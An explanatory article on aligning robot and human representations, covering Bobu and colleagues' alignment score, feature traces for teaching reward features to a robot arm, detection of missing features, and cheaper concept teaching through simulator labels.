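# Teaching machines human concepts: one at a time or all at once

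## What it means for a person and a machine to share a representation

In robotics, where the machine has to do something for a person, representation alignment is the degree to which one can recover the person's way of summing up a situation from the machine's. Other fields use the term more broadly. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree. These systems may be, for example, a macaque and a human looking at the same photographs.

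The usual example is a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) used a scene of this kind with a real seven-joint arm. The full state of the arm and the objects around it is 97 numbers (joint angles, positions and rotations). The laptop's owner cares how far the mug is from the laptop, whether the mug is tilting, and perhaps how near the arm comes to her, but she has no interest in most of those numbers. The last concern has a basis, since Bobu's MIT talk *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* described an assistive robot that moved a cup to within inches of her face.

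A *representation* is the summary of observations that a person or machine uses to make judgements and choose actions. A *feature*, such as distance to the laptop, is a function that gives each situation a number for how strongly one aspect is present. A *concept* is an aspect of the world that a person can recognise and usually name. "Cup upright" is a concept, and a function that returns 1 for an upright cup and 0 for an overturned one is a feature that captures it.

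Engineers can build a *feature set*, a representation made of separately learned features, one for each concept. Or they can train a network to produce an *embedding*, a short vector whose dimensions the network learns together, with none assigned to a concept in advance. These dimensions may not match the concepts people have words for, so engineers have to inspect them after training to find out.

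A *reward function* builds on the representation and scores situations or behaviours by how much a person wants them. Roboticists often write it as a weighted sum of features, so the reward can depend only on those features, and the weights set how much each one counts. For example, a path might gain points for each centimetre between mug and laptop and lose points for tilt. The robot plans the path with the highest total. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a paper from MIT and New York University, still uses a weighted sum.

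The robot has to infer the weights from what the person does, such as a demonstration or a push on the arm, and a bad representation can spoil the inference. Suppose she pushes the arm away from the laptop, but the robot has no feature for distance to the laptop. It can only explain the push with a feature it does have. It might infer that she likes the mug high above the table, and from then on carry the coffee higher but still over the laptop.

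A robot with access to every sensor reading can also go wrong by learning a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that holds in the training data for reasons unconnected with what the person wants. If the laptop stood at the left edge of the desk in every demonstration, then "keep away from the laptop" and "keep to the right" fit the data equally well. If the person meant the first rule and the robot learns the second, the error does no harm until somebody moves the laptop.

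A representation is *disentangled* if each dimension responds to only one underlying factor, and *entangled* if one dimension mixes several factors or one factor is spread over several dimensions. It is *interpretable* to a particular person if she can tell what its parts track and predict what changing one of them will do. A disentangled representation need not be interpretable. In their short position paper *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) point out that the factors an algorithm separates without human supervision may not correspond to any concept the person has.

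### Two choices behind "all at once"

The contrast between teaching concepts one at a time and teaching them together has a clear source in robotics. Bobu's Berkeley dissertation, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2023), which shares its title with the position paper, has one chapter on "One-by-One Representation Learning" and another on "All-at-Once Representation Learning". The phrase "all at once" is ambiguous, though. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn against learning "both at once", meaning the representation and the reward, but they describe their own method as learning features "all-at-once, rather than one at a time", meaning together with each other.

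A designer therefore has to choose whether the machine learns its concepts separately or jointly, and whether it learns the representation before the task or together with it. Any combination is possible, at least in principle.

The main argument for learning the representation first is that it can be reused. In the example from *SIRL*, a household robot brings coffee to the table every morning. On some days it carries the owner's favourite mug low, so that a slip won't break it; on others the steam from a meal confuses its cameras and she wants it to keep well clear of the table. Usually the mug should stay away from the laptop, but a single espresso can go right beside it to leave the rest of the table free. Her preferences keep changing, but the features they depend on (height above the table, distance to the laptop) stay the same, so a robot that has those features needs only new weights.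 Bobu and Peng call this strategy "divide and conquer" and add that a demonstration shows how to do a task but only indirectly shows what matters in it.

Sharing a representation takes extra teaching, because a person has to give the machine input about the representation itself, which doesn't directly accomplish a task. If each concept is to be represented separately, the person also has to know what the concepts are, and Bobu and colleagues doubt that people can always break their own representation down into teachable parts.

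*End-to-end learning* learns the representation and the task together from task data such as demonstrations. Feature traces take the opposite approach, teaching one concept at a time, and the robot learns each concept before giving it any weight in the reward. A feature trace is a path along which a person leads the robot from states where a feature is strong to states where it is weak. Methods that make a single concept easier to teach, for instance by having a simulator produce most of the labelled examples, also teach concepts one at a time and before the robot uses them in the reward.

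Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts and then compute an answer from those predictions. They learn a labelled set of concepts jointly, in some versions before the task and in others along with it. A language model can replace the human labeller by proposing and labelling the concepts, which need not change whether they are learned jointly or when they are learned relative to the task. Similarity queries, which ask a person which of several behaviours are most alike, train a whole embedding jointly before the task. Methods that look for factors without human labels also learn them jointly, usually with no particular task in view. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few learned directions, are trained after that other network has learned its task. Editing by spoken correction, as in the 2026 paper, alternates between adding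 or changing named features and refitting the weights, so it falls somewhere between learning concepts before the task and learning them along with it.

Teaching concepts separately in advance should reduce the risk of spurious correlations, since the data vary the one thing the person is trying to convey, but it doesn't remove the risk. Using feature traces, Bobu and colleagues found it "surprisingly difficult" to train a feature on positions and rotations together, even after they had cut the arm's 97 numbers to 36 (27 position coordinates and 9 entries describing the hand's rotation). Four of their six features were largely unaffected, but personal space around a human and distance to a laptop that stood somewhere new at test time were learned less well. Their main results therefore come from networks that received only positions or only rotations.

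They also tried an automatic fix, which trained briefly on each group of inputs using half the traces and kept whichever group better predicted the other half. It picked the right group in about 85% of experiments and made the feature worse when it picked the wrong one. So even when a person teaches exactly one concept, the network can still use the wrong inputs to represent it.

### Four requirements and one score

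*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Andreea Bobu, Andi Peng, Pulkit Agrawal, Julie Shah and Anca Dragan, 2024) reviews more than 100 papers on robot learning. It defines success in sharing a representation by four things that a robot's representation ought to do.

1. It should capture everything relevant to the task, so that some reward function built on it matches what the person wants. Their cautionary case is a cleaning robot with a reward for dust collected, whose best plan is to dump the dust and sweep it up again. Nothing in its representation registers dust put back on the floor.
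2. It should capture nothing irrelevant, because an irrelevant dimension is an opening for spurious correlations.
3. It should take little human time and effort to learn.
4. It should be interpretable, so that people can understand the system and explain what it does.

These requirements conflict. Raw sensor readings meet the first better than anything else could, provided the sensors pick up what matters, but they fail the second and third badly. A short list of hand-picked features does well on the second and fourth but will probably leave out something that matters.

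The authors then fold the requirements into one number. Write R(s) for the robot's representation of a situation s, and H(s) for the person's. Both are lists of numbers, and they can differ in length. The alignment score is

**alignment = − min over F of Σ ‖F·R(s) − H(s)‖² − λ · dim(R)**

F is a matrix of fixed weights that turns the robot's list into a guess at the person's list by adding up multiples of the robot's entries. The double bars with the square give the squared error of that guess, which is the sum of the squared differences for each of the person's features. The Σ adds these errors over all situations (strictly, over all sequences of states, since both parties may need to look for a while before they know what they are looking at). "Min over F" picks the matrix with the smallest total error. The minus sign turns a small error into a high score, and the highest possible score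 for this term is zero. The term covers the first requirement, because no F can recover what R leaves out.

The last term covers the second requirement. dim(R) is the number of dimensions in the robot's representation, and λ is the penalty per dimension, which the designer sets. When the authors recomputed earlier experiments with this score, they fixed λ at 0.0001, so four features carry a penalty of 0.0004. The raw input in one of those experiments, a simulated arm's whole trajectory, has 2,037 numbers and would carry a penalty of about 0.2.

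The formula accounts for the third requirement by restricting F to linear maps. A more flexible function, such as a large neural network, might recover the person's features from almost any representation, but somebody would have to supply many labelled examples to fit it. Bobu and colleagues use linear maps as a stand-in for "easy to fit" and cite empirical work in support. This convention seems reasonable, but the formula doesn't count labels, hours or questions, so two methods that reach the same representation get the same score even if one of them required a week of a person's time.

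The fourth requirement, interpretability, has no term because, the authors say, it comes "almost for free" with the others. If the robot can learn a good translation from its representation into the person's, it can show her situations labelled with the translated values, and she can see whether it has understood. They add that the translation itself must be understandable to her, perhaps with the help of language or visualisations.

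The score is hard to use in practice because nobody can observe a person's H(s) directly. In the recomputed experiments, H(s) was a list of features chosen by the experimenters, and the authors say they have no practical method for maximising the score. Treating "the person" as a single individual is also a simplification. For several people with different concerns, the authors suggest aligning the robot with the union of their representations, with each one separately, or with the union first and then each one. The union grows whenever another person cares about something new, and each added dimension incurs a penalty of λ.

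### Three robots and one mug

A small example with made-up numbers shows what the score captures and what it misses. The person's representation has two features, the mug's distance to the laptop, d, and its tilt, t, both scaled so that −1 is low and +1 is high. There are four situations, one for each combination of near or far with upright or tilted.

One robot has d and t as separate features. Another has their sum and difference, (d + t)/√2 and (d − t)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps the scale the same. The last has d but no feature for tilt. The scores below are for λ = 0.0001.

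| Robot | What it holds | Smallest total error | Cost of dimensions | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | d and t | 0 | 0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Mixed | (d + t)/√2 and (d − t)/√2 | 0 | 0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| No tilt | d | 4 | 0.0001 | −4.0001 |

The robot without tilt does badly, as it should. Across the four situations d carries no information about t, so its best guess for tilt is 0 every time, which is off by 1 in each of the four. (A designer who set λ above 4 would prefer this robot. The price per dimension has to be small relative to the error from a missing concept.)

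The separate robot and the mixed robot both have zero error. Adding the mixed robot's two numbers and dividing by √2 recovers distance, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 recovers tilt. Both steps are linear, so F can do them. Yet the mixed robot is a standard example of entanglement, because each of its dimensions responds to both concepts and neither dimension is something a person would name.

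The same is true of any reversible linear mixing of a robot's representation, because F can undo it with the same error and the same number of dimensions. The score therefore does not detect linear entanglement, though it does detect some nonlinear entanglement. A robot that holds d and the product d × t has all the information, since in this example multiplying the two numbers gives t. But no linear map can do that multiplication, and the robot scores −4.0002, slightly below the robot with no information about tilt.

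Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the same blind spot more generally. Suppose one system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression, which fits a linear map as the alignment score does, rates the two as identical. Representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between situations inside each system, rates them as very different. But this second method would not help with the mug, because taking a normalised sum and difference only rotates and flips the representation, which leaves all straight-line distances the same. A measure has to compare individual dimensions to tell the separate robot from the mixed one.

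The choice of situations also matters. If we keep only the two in which d and t agree, the near, upright mug and the far, tilted one, distance predicts tilt perfectly. The robot without tilt then has an error of zero and wins at −0.0001 because its representation is shorter. The formula avoids this by summing over all situations, but any actual test uses a sample. Among possible mistakes, the 2026 paper lists incomplete feature sets, irrelevant features, and features at the wrong level of abstraction, such as "distance to the laptop" where the user meant all electronics. A sample could miss this last mistake in the same way if it included only desks with no other device, where the narrow and broad features agree.

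The "almost for free" claim is true, within limits, for the mixed robot. Once the robot has F, it can label every situation with the correct distance and tilt, and its owner can check the labels without being told about sums and differences. With noiseless labels, two well-chosen situations would be enough to work out F.

But she has to provide those labels, and to do that she must already have chosen distance and tilt as the concepts. This is much of the work of teaching concepts one by one, done after training instead. Two labels won't be enough for a real embedding with hundreds of dimensions and noisy human answers. Interpretability by translation therefore seems to take additional human effort, which is the third requirement and isn't counted in the score.

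Translation also leaves the robot's internal representation unchanged, which matters when someone wants to correct the robot. The method that Bobu and colleagues used for physical corrections changes only the weight of the feature that a push altered most, on the grounds that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. In the separate robot, a push that straightens the cup changes the weight on tilt. In the mixed robot, the same push moves both dimensions by equal amounts, and adjusting either weight also changes how much the robot values distance from the laptop. Translating first and learning the weights on the translated features would avoid this, but that amounts to turning the mixed robot into the separate one.

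A further gap, which seems the most serious, is that the translation covers only the concepts the person already has. If the separate robot has a third dimension for the brightness of the desk lamp, its score slips from −0.0002 to −0.0003, the best F puts zero weight on the lamp, and every translated label for distance and tilt stays correct. But the reward function uses all three dimensions. If the lamp happened to be on in the demonstrations that went well, the robot may learn to value a lit desk more than keeping the laptop dry, and its owner could look through any number of correctly labelled examples without finding out.

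## Teaching a robot one feature at a time with feature traces

Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL) adds concepts to a robot's feature set one at a time. A person teaches each feature by moving the robot's arm, and a small neural network learns the feature from those movements. Bobu and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 for a robot that already has some features but lacks one the person cares about. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended it to a robot that starts with no features.

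### Movements instead of numbers

Bobu and colleagues give two reasons against teaching "close to the laptop" by having a person score many arm positions from 0 to 1 and fitting a function to the scores by regression. The robot would need a very large set of labels to learn anything useful, which is too much work for a person, and people are unreliable when they have to put precise numbers on what they want. Someone who rates the mug's closeness at 0.6 now might say 0.4 for the same position ten minutes later. She will have much less trouble saying which of two positions is closer.

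A feature trace gives the robot many such comparisons in a single movement. The person places the robot's hand above the middle of the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and leads it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The feature should never get stronger along the way, so each state ranks at least as high as the states that follow it. She repeats this from different heights and in different directions. She can guide a household arm by hand, while a larger machine may need remote control or a simulator.

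The features in these experiments measure things to avoid, so their values are high where the robot shouldn't be. To teach tilt, the person starts with the cup upside down and turns it upright. To teach height above the table, she starts high and comes down to the surface. To teach personal space, she starts right in front of the human and stops at the edge of an imaginary ellipse that extends further in front of the human than to the sides.

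By default, the method assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. This does not hold for every feature. For example, one test feature has a high value above either of two objects and a somewhat lower value in the gap between them, so a trace that starts in the gap starts at an intermediate value. In such cases, the person can label the start or end of the trace with a percentage, and the algorithm shifts the network's value for that state by the matching fraction of the feature's range before comparing it with other states. At most two states per trace need these numeric labels.

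### The two losses

The network takes a state s and returns a number φ(s), the strength of the feature. To train it, Bobu and colleagues turn any two values into a probability that the first state ranks above the second:

**P(s above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))**

This is a softmax over two states, and statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If the network gives the two states the values 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. The *ordering loss* goes through all pairs of states from the same trace and adds up the negative logarithms:

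**ordering loss = − Σ log P(earlier state above later state)**

A pair in the right order with a gap of 1 adds 0.31 to the loss, a tie adds 0.69, and a pair in the wrong order by 1 adds 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total. Since a misordered pair adds only a finite amount, the person doesn't have to move the arm perfectly. If her hand wavers, a few pairs will contradict the others, but the network can still order most of them correctly.

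The ordering loss alone leaves each trace on its own scale. The network could assign values from 10 down to 6 along one trace and from 5 down to 1 along another, and every ordering would hold even though both traces start above the same laptop. The *equivalence loss* removes this freedom. It takes every pair of starting states, and every pair of end states, and penalises the network for being able to tell which of the two ranks higher:

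**equivalence loss = − Σ [log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]**

The cost per pair is lowest, at 1.39, when the two values are equal and both probabilities are 0.5. It rises to 1.63 for a gap of 1 and 2.25 for a gap of 2. Bobu and colleagues also tried penalising the distance between the two values directly, but that gave worse features. The full loss is the ordering loss plus λ times the equivalence loss, with λ set to 10. (This λ has nothing to do with the price per dimension in the alignment score.)

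In the 2022 experiments a trace had 31 states on average. A trace of that length contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten of them contain 4,650. The ten starting states add 45 equivalence pairs and the ten end states another 45. With so few equivalence pairs, training could get stuck at a solution where different traces start at quite different values. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues put each equivalence pair into the data five times in addition to multiplying its loss by 10, which gives the 90 pairs about the weight of 4,500. (The 2021 paper reports 39 states per trace, which would make 741 pairs from each.)

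The data contain less information than the figure of 4,650 implies. A trace of 31 states contains at most 30 separate comparisons, because the other 435 follow from knowing that each state ranks above the next. The person chose where to start, which way to go and where to stop, and the robot recorded everything in between, so even those 30 comparisons don't come from 30 decisions.

Errors therefore come in clusters. Suppose she means to start above the laptop's centre but starts five steps short of it, passes over the centre and carries on in a straight line. Each of the first five states then ranks above later states that are nearer the centre. This one mistake produces 25 wrong pairs, which all pull the peak of the feature to the same side, whereas independent mistakes would tend to cancel out. Repeating the trace doesn't help. Bobu and colleagues point out that giving the same trace ten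 times is no different from giving it once. It is therefore better to think of ten traces as roughly ten answers than as several thousand.

Traces also don't record how quickly the feature fades. A feature that declines steadily from the laptop's centre and one that stays high until the last few centimetres put the states in the same order, and both satisfy the equivalence condition. The network's tendency towards smooth functions presumably determines which shape it learns. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a distorted feature changes how the robot trades off distance from the laptop against everything else. The distortion would also count as error in a linear alignment score.

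### From features to a reward

Once the network has learned a feature, the robot rescales the network's output so that the weights of different features are comparable. The robot then has to find those weights.

The 2022 version works offline, before the robot starts its task. The person teaches every feature she considers relevant, one at a time, and then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task. The robot applies a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. It assumes that a person is more likely to demonstrate a path the higher its reward, with the probability growing exponentially. In each round it plans its own paths under the current weights, between the same start and goal points as the demonstrations, and compares the feature totals:

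**new weight = old weight + α × (average total in the demonstrations − average total in the robot's paths)**

Here α sets the size of the step. Say the laptop feature adds up to 2 along the demonstrations and to 10 along the robot's own paths. With α at 0.1, the weight on the laptop feature drops by 0.8 and the next planned path swings wider around the laptop. The weights stop changing when the totals agree. (Bobu and colleagues print the update with a minus sign, which is correct for a cost that the robot minimises but not for a reward.)

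The 2021 version works online, while the robot is carrying out the task with the features it already has. When the person sees something she doesn't like, she pushes the robot's arm, and the robot goes through the following steps.

1. It estimates how well its existing features can explain the push.
2. If the estimate falls below a threshold, it stops and asks for feature traces. It trains a new feature on them and adds it to the set with a weight of zero.
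3. It returns to the original push and works out what path the person seems to have wanted, by bending the rest of the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push.
4. It compares the feature totals of the bent path with those of the planned one and changes a single weight, that of the feature with the largest difference. After a round of teaching, this is the new feature.
5. It plans a new path and carries on.

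If the estimate is above the threshold, the robot skips the traces and goes to the third step. Having the feature first helps in practice because a single push can be enough to set one weight, though it would be far too little data to train a network.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

The confidence estimate comes from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). Robots that learn from people commonly use a number, β, to represent how reliably a person acts on her preferences. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she comes closer to following her preferences perfectly. Designers normally fix β in advance, but in the 2020 paper the robot estimates it. If a person's behaviour looks random under every weighting of the robot's features, she probably cares about something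 the robot has no feature for.

For a push, the estimate depends on how much effort the person wasted:

**confidence = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))**

In this formula, u is the push she gave, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is a constant for how much people dislike effort. Imagine a robot whose only feature is height above the table. The person pushes the arm mostly sideways, away from the laptop, and the arm sinks a little. If her push had a strength of 5 and a straight downward push of 3 would have lowered the arm just as far, the difference of squares is 25 − 9 = 16. If she had instead lowered it that far by pushing almost straight down with a strength of 3.1, the difference would have been 9.61 − 9 = 0.61, and the robot's confidence would have been about 26 times as high.

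The absolute size of the confidence value means little because it changes with λ, so the 2020 method calibrates it. The experimenters asked 12 people to correct a particular feature, computed the confidence with and without that feature in the robot's set, and fitted a distribution to each group. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017), and mostly close to zero when it didn't. FERL replaces the two distributions with a threshold of 0.1, which Bobu and colleagues did not tune extensively.

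When a robot using the 2020 method lacked the feature a person was trying to correct, it could do little except learn less from the push, but this still helped. In a study with another 12 people, the arm carried a cup too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and participants pushed it to correct it. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the version that estimated confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a version that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, there was no significant difference. FERL adds a way to teach the robot the missing feature.

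The robot's confidence estimate can be too high or too low. In one test of the 2020 method, 12 people demonstrated how to move a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, a feature that the robot didn't have. Some of the paths also happened to stay well clear of a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From a path like this, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Only the people who took a short route past the laptop gave demonstrations that the robot couldn't explain. When the experimenters pooled the demonstrations from all 12 people, the robot's confidence was correctly low.

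The robot made the opposite error when people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table. Its feature added up the distance to the table along the whole path, so a perfect demonstration would lower the cup straight to the surface and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually because that is a more natural movement. The robot had the right feature, but it treated a single demonstration as noise and needed all 12 to identify what people wanted.

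The robot can confuse a missing feature with slight human noise, which Bobu and colleagues call perhaps the biggest limitation of the approach. The problem gets worse as the robot's set of possible rewards gets richer, because some combination of features will nearly always explain a single push fairly well. The only remedy they see is more input and greater variety in it. They add that the estimate cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave, as in the table example.

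The two errors have different consequences for a robot that runs FERL. If it overlooks a missing feature, it changes the wrong weight. If it mistakes a clumsy push for a sign of a missing feature, it interrupts the task and asks for traces of something it already has. A robot may also have a feature that works in the kitchen where it learned it but not in the next one. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that treats this as a missing feature will keep adding new ones, which can lead to spurious correlations. Their method tries to tell the two situations apart. If the feature is absent, the robot learns a new one, and if it exists but doesn't carry over, the robot expands its training data by augmentation. They demonstrated this on a simulated seven-joint arm with physical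 human corrections.

### How good the features were

Bobu and colleagues first tested feature learning on a real seven-joint arm with an expert, someone who knew how the algorithm worked. They chose six features: height above the table, tilt of the cup, horizontal distance to a laptop (within 30 centimetres), the same distance with the laptop somewhere new at test time, personal space around a human, and avoidance of two objects and the gap between them. For the features that depend on position, the network received 27 numbers, three coordinates for each of the seven joints and two objects.

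The expert recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the two objects. The experimenters trained networks on subsets of different sizes, ten times for each size, and measured the squared error on 10,000 states drawn from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. They divided this error by that of an untrained network, so a score of 1 means training did not reduce the error.

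For all six features, the trained network did far better than an untrained one. Four traces were enough to learn table height and laptop distance well, while the other features needed more. For most features, adding traces reduced the error and made the results depend less on which traces the network received. The two-object feature was the hardest to learn. With ten traces, the network learned roughly where the objects were but missed the finer structure around them. When the experimenters cut the input to the nine numbers that give the positions of the hand and the two objects, the network learned that structure too.

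So the traces did contain the necessary information, but the irrelevant inputs made the feature harder to learn. The joints of an arm move together, and a few traces aren't enough for a network to learn that the hand matters and the elbow doesn't. For the same reason, someone who knew what the feature was about had to choose in advance whether to give the network positions or rotations. In a home, the robot would have to use the imperfect automatic selection or ask the user which inputs are relevant, a question the user may find strange. The 2022 paper leaves much larger inputs, such as camera images, to future work.

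The test with non-experts took place during the pandemic, so the 12 participants used a mouse to move a simulated arm on a screen. They were aged 18 to 30, 11 of them were men, and all had a technical background. After a video, a manual and a ten-minute practice session with feedback, each gave ten traces for table height, laptop distance and personal space, without seeing the results until the end.

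The novices' features had much lower errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001). Their errors did not differ significantly from those of the expert features, which Bobu and colleagues taught in the simulator (p = 0.096). With 12 people, this is weak evidence that the two are equal, and Bobu and colleagues don't claim they are. They expected some loss of quality and describe the novices' features as much closer to the experts' than to random ones.

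Most participants reported that they knew what traces to give. Several said the mouse made traces difficult to give, and one thought moving the arm by hand would have been a lot easier. The evidence that people found the procedure undemanding was weaker. Those who did better than average on all three features were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the outcome. If that held up in a larger group, a robot could make some use of a teacher's doubts about a feature.

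### Against learning everything from demonstrations

Good features are useful only if they lead to a better reward. The natural alternative is to learn the reward end-to-end from demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a maximum-entropy version of this approach, which used a network with two layers of 128 units.

In the online comparison, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The missing feature was laptop distance in one task, table height in another and personal space in the third. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and one of the known ones. It gave no weight to the tilt of the cup, which was included to test whether the methods would learn to ignore it. The end-to-end network also received the known features. An expert provided its demonstrations, choosing them to be as informative as possible, and they were about twice as long as the feature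 traces (61 states versus 31).

FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than the end-to-end network's at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). FERL's error kept falling with more traces. The network's error showed no such trend for up to ten demonstrations and depended heavily on which demonstrations it had received. When the experimenters planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal points, the paths planned with FERL's reward scored better under the true reward.

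FERL kept its advantage when novices taught it the missing feature in the simulator, even though the end-to-end network still had expert demonstrations from the real arm (p < 0.0001). However, an expert supplied the pushes that set the weight of the novices' feature, so this result applies only to teaching features, not to the whole procedure.

In the offline comparison, the robot had to learn the whole reward from scratch. The reward depended on table height alone, on table height and laptop distance, or on both of these and personal space. FERL received at most ten traces and one demonstration per feature, while the end-to-end network received at most ten demonstrations per feature. In the three-feature task, these limits come to roughly 1,120 recorded states for FERL and 1,920 for the end-to-end network.

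With an expert's features, FERL again learned the more accurate reward overall (p < 0.0001). On the one-feature task, the end-to-end network caught up once it had enough demonstrations, as one might expect for a feature as simple as height. The quality of the planned paths did not differ significantly across the three tasks together. Bobu and colleagues suspected that including the easy one-feature task obscured a difference, so they repeated the test without that task and found one. Their explanation is plausible, but they chose the second test after seeing the first result, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned test.

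With the novices' features, FERL showed no reliable advantage. Bobu and colleagues advise taking this "with a grain of salt", because the end-to-end network had expert data from a real arm while the novices had to work with a mouse. But FERL won the online comparison, which had the same imbalance. In that comparison the robot started with two exact features and only the third was noisy, whereas offline every feature in the reward was noisy, and no choice of weights can repair a feature that is wrong. It therefore seems likely that errors add up as a person teaches more features, which is a problem for any plan to build a whole representation one concept at a time. The study could not settle whether novices would do well enough with a real arm.

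Traces are likely to be more informative than demonstrations, which show only indirectly what matters. A good demonstration never passes directly over the laptop, so it gives the robot no data from the region it should avoid, whereas a trace starts there. A trace also ranks its individual states, while a demonstration only indicates that the path as a whole was good.

The comparison also favours FERL for reasons mostly unrelated to traces. The true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features the teachers had in mind, and FERL also learns a weighted sum. Bobu and colleagues partly checked this by giving the end-to-end method a simpler reward, a weighted sum of up to ten random, untrained features. This version did worse than the full network in every task, so a simple formula is not enough without the right features. They did not test a reward that depends on something nobody thought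 to teach, which may be the normal case in a real home. They also did not compare the methods by how much time a person spends. The number of recorded states is only a rough substitute, since planning a useful trace could take longer than making it.

### What remained open, and later work

In all these experiments, the experimenters told the teachers which feature to teach. In the online version, a person who pushes the arm because she dislikes what the robot is doing must recognise which concept lay behind her push and then demonstrate that concept in isolation. Bobu and colleagues consider it fair to assume that people who intervene know what they were trying to correct, but they list this among the things still to test. They also doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. Hard limits, where a feature jumps from acceptable to unacceptable, could be cumbersome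 to convey through a gradual movement.

The method also doesn't check quality, so a badly taught feature goes into the set like any other. The result with the novices shows the possible consequences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could reuse its confidence estimate to check whether the enlarged feature set explains the original push. It could also show the person a picture of the feature, or examples of the behaviour it leads to, and let her decide whether to keep it.

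Some later work improves the step from features to weights. A robot may have the right feature but misjudge how much it matters because few demonstrations involved it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot detect such features, tell the person in ordinary language which ones it is unsure about, and ask for demonstrations aimed at them. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real arm, this recovered the reward significantly better than requesting demonstrations at random or passively collecting more data. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) pursues the same goal by asking the person which of several behaviours they prefer. It assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so teaching a concept missing from that list still requires a method like FERL.

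*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds a second way to make a feature trace. When a person leads the arm away from a laptop, the hand, elbow and other joints all move, and any of them could account for the change in the feature. The 2026 method also lets the person move the laptop while the robot's motion stays fixed, so only the laptop's movement can explain the change. This should help with spurious correlations for features that relate the robot to objects around it. It doesn't help with tilt, because moving things around the desk doesn't change the angle of the cup, so a person would still have to teach that feature by turning the robot's hand.

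## Making a single concept cheaper to teach

In the feature-trace experiments, the networks took at most a few dozen numbers as input. A robot with a depth camera works from a *point cloud*, a large set of points on the visible surfaces around it. A network may need thousands of labelled examples to learn a concept from such data, far more than a user will supply. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the person teach a small network that works on simple geometry. That network then labels the training data for a large one.

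### Teaching in a simulator

The teaching takes place in a simulator, which has exact values for each object's position, orientation and bounding box (a box that fits tightly around the object). Bobu and colleagues call these values *privileged information* because the robot has them during training but not when it works in a real kitchen.

To teach "near", the person looks at simulated scenes with two objects and answers 1 if they are near each other and 0 if they are not. A network with three layers of 256 units learns to predict her answers from the geometry. The simulator then generates 80,000 random scenes and the small network labels them all. Finally a PointNet, a standard network for point clouds, learns to predict these labels from what a camera would have recorded. The method relies on the fact that a scene keeps its label however one describes it:

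**φ\*(s) = φ_low(geometry of s) = φ_high(point cloud of s)**

Here φ\* is the person's concept, φ_low is the small network and φ_high is the PointNet. The equalities hold only approximately, and any systematic mistake in the small network also goes into the PointNet's training data.

In a *label query*, the person answers a yes-or-no question about a scene, while in a *demonstration query* she arranges the objects herself to show an example. An expert user labelled 100 scenes in 2 minutes but needed 10 minutes to give 100 demonstrations.

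Label queries are quick, but random scenes rarely show the concept. Two objects in random places will seldom be one above the other. For seven of the nine concepts in the experiments, random scenes contained on average 8 positive examples for every 100 negative ones, so 500 random questions would turn up fewer than 40 positives. The robot can choose better questions by *active learning*, which means using what it has learned so far to pick the next ones. Bobu and colleagues tried several strategies, retraining the small network after every 100 answers:

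- *Random* queries explore new scenes.
- *Confusion* queries look for a scene to which the current network gives a value of 0.5, halfway between yes and no.
- *Confrand* picks one of these two strategies at random for each question.
- *Augment* can be added to any of them. It takes a scene that has already received the rarer answer and changes it slightly, which is likely to produce another example of the same kind.

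No strategy was best for every concept, but confrand did best overall, and augment helped most when there were few labels. PointNet takes too long to train for this back-and-forth to be practical.

The robot can also ask three *feature queries*, which are about the concept rather than a scene. It asks whether the concept concerns a single object, whether the objects' absolute positions matter or only their relation to each other, and whether size matters. Each answer can remove inputs from the small network. If "upright" concerns only the mug, for instance, the can's position can be left out. These questions sped up learning for all nine concepts. They could also help choose the inputs for feature traces, since a user can answer "does the size of the objects matter?" without knowing anything about networks.

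### Where direct learning fails

Three of the nine concepts, "near" and two versions of "above", depend only on where the objects are. One version of "above" is based on an angle and the other on how much the bounding boxes overlap when seen from overhead. The other six concepts also depend on an object's orientation. They are "upright", horizontal and vertical alignment, and three relations to another object's own front or top. A formula for each concept supplied all the answers, so no real user took part in these experiments.

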